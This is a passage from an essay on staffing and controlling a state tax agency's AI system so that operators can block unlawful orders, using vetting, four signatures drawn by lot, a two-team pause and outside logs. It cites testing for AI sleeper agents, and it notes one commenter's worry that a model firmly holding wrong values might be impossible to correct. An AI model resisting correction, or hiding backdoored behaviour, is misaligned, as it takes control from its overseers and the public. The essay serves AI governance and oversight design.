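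Better tests would also help, but they need money and access to the developers' work. IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a brief from an American think tank, proposes a $250 million pilot to test leading companies' data selection and later training for hidden behavior. These tests would cover the supplier's part of the process, which the state's own crew never sees.

The model itself could also refuse an unlawful order. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter proposed that companies never create "helpful-only" versions of their models, which do whatever a user asks. A model that refused to target a party's donors would give the public some protection even if all twelve operators were willing. But whoever controls the training could remove that refusal, so the protection still depends partly on the crew. Another commenter worried that if a model held firmly to the wrong values, people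 might be unable to correct it.

### When safety-minded staff leave

The people willing to run these systems may also be changing. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, 2026, *AISN #81*). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged others to quit.

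Departures like these can warn the public, and attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's. Departures also change who is left to refuse an order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 qualified people are very worried about safety and that half of those 30 leave the field. The worried share falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent. If a state then picks twelve people at random, the chance that none of them is worried rises from about 1 percent to about 10 percent.

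A few public resignations can't show that anything on this scale has happened, and the people who worry about AI safety may not be the ones who would refuse to target a political party's donors. But states recruit from the same small pool as the companies, and vetters could make the loss worse. If they treated public criticism of AI companies as a poor attitude, as the Air Force treated moral doubts about nuclear weapons, they would reject some of the people who had left for reasons of conscience. A state that wants a crew able to refuse should count a principled resignation in a candidate's favor, or at least not against them.

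### A crew of twelve

The tax agency could combine the useful parts of nuclear vetting with limits on what any operator can do alone. This design assigns two people to each of the six powers and divides the twelve people into three teams of four. Builders handle training and instructions, keepers hold the weights and grant access, and auditors keep the logs and control the shutdown. The agency appoints the builders, an independent civil service commission appoints the keepers, and the legislature's audit office appoints the auditors. Members of a team learn each other's work, and each team has one trained reserve.

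Any change to the model or its instructions needs four signatures, from two builders, one keeper and one auditor. A computer outside the agency picks the signers at random. If any signer refuses, the change stops and goes to a review panel, which must answer within two days. The panel has one member each from the agency, the legislature and the courts.

Drawing the signers by lot matters because a ruler who could choose them would look for willing ones. Suppose each operator independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing an unlawful change. A ruler who can choose anyone in each team will find the four signatures he needs about 90 percent of the time, but if the computer draws the signers, all four will agree only about 24 percent of the time (0.7^4). A refusal must not simply lead to another draw, or the ruler could keep drawing until he got four willing people.

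The 24 percent figure also depends on signers recognizing an unlawful change. If half of those who would refuse don't notice it, each signer's chance of refusing falls to 15 percent and the change goes through about 52 percent of the time. The auditors therefore test every change on a large set of past returns before anyone signs, and outside specialists choose some of the groups to compare.

Any two people from different teams can also pause the system for 48 hours. If each crew member has a 30 percent chance of acting against an unlawful use, the chance that people in at least two teams will do so is about 85 percent. If the state has chosen its crew for loyalty to the ruler and each member's chance is only 5 percent, the figure falls to about 9 percent. Vetting can therefore make the crew more or less likely to stop an unlawful order, depending on what the vetters select for.

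| Check | Who carries it out | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, crime and foreign-contact checks | National investigators | The state, from spies and thieves |
| Slow connection for data leaving the weights | Keepers and outside engineers | The state, from theft |
| Tests before each change | Auditors and outside specialists | The public, from hidden bias |
| Four signatures drawn by lot | Signers from all three teams | The public from an unlawful order, and the state from a lone saboteur |
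| Copy of the logs outside the agency | Legislature's audit office | The public, from a cover-up |
| Pause by two people | Any two teams | The public, from misuse already under way |
| Approval of removals | Review panel | Operators who refuse, and through them the public |
| Tests of the model for hidden behavior | Laboratory independent of the supplier | The state and the public |
| Questions about loyalty to the leader | Nobody | They would protect only the ruler, so the design leaves them out |

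This design gives the ruler no special protection. The same tests and signatures would obstruct a builder who tried to target the ruler's own donors. The agency head can suspend an operator immediately for stealing data or being drunk at work, but only the panel can make the removal permanent, and the body that appointed the operator names the replacement.

Signers would sometimes stop lawful changes as well. If each signer has a 2 percent chance of wrongly refusing, about 8 percent of lawful changes will go to the panel. A tax agency can tolerate the delay, since few audits are urgent.

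The design also depends on keeping the three appointing bodies separate. If the ruler gains control of only the builders, and they always agree, an unlawful change gets through about 49 percent of the time instead of 24 percent. If one party controls the agency, the commission and the legislature, all twelve operators may follow the same patron, and requiring their signatures will provide very little protection. The outside copy of the logs would then be useful mainly to a later government or a court.

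A military system would need different rules, because an enemy could exploit a 48-hour pause and a wrongful pause could leave the country undefended. A pause could return the system to the last version that all three teams had approved instead of switching it off. Operators could then block a suspicious change without disabling the defense, but the pause would not stop an unlawful order that the older version would also carry out.
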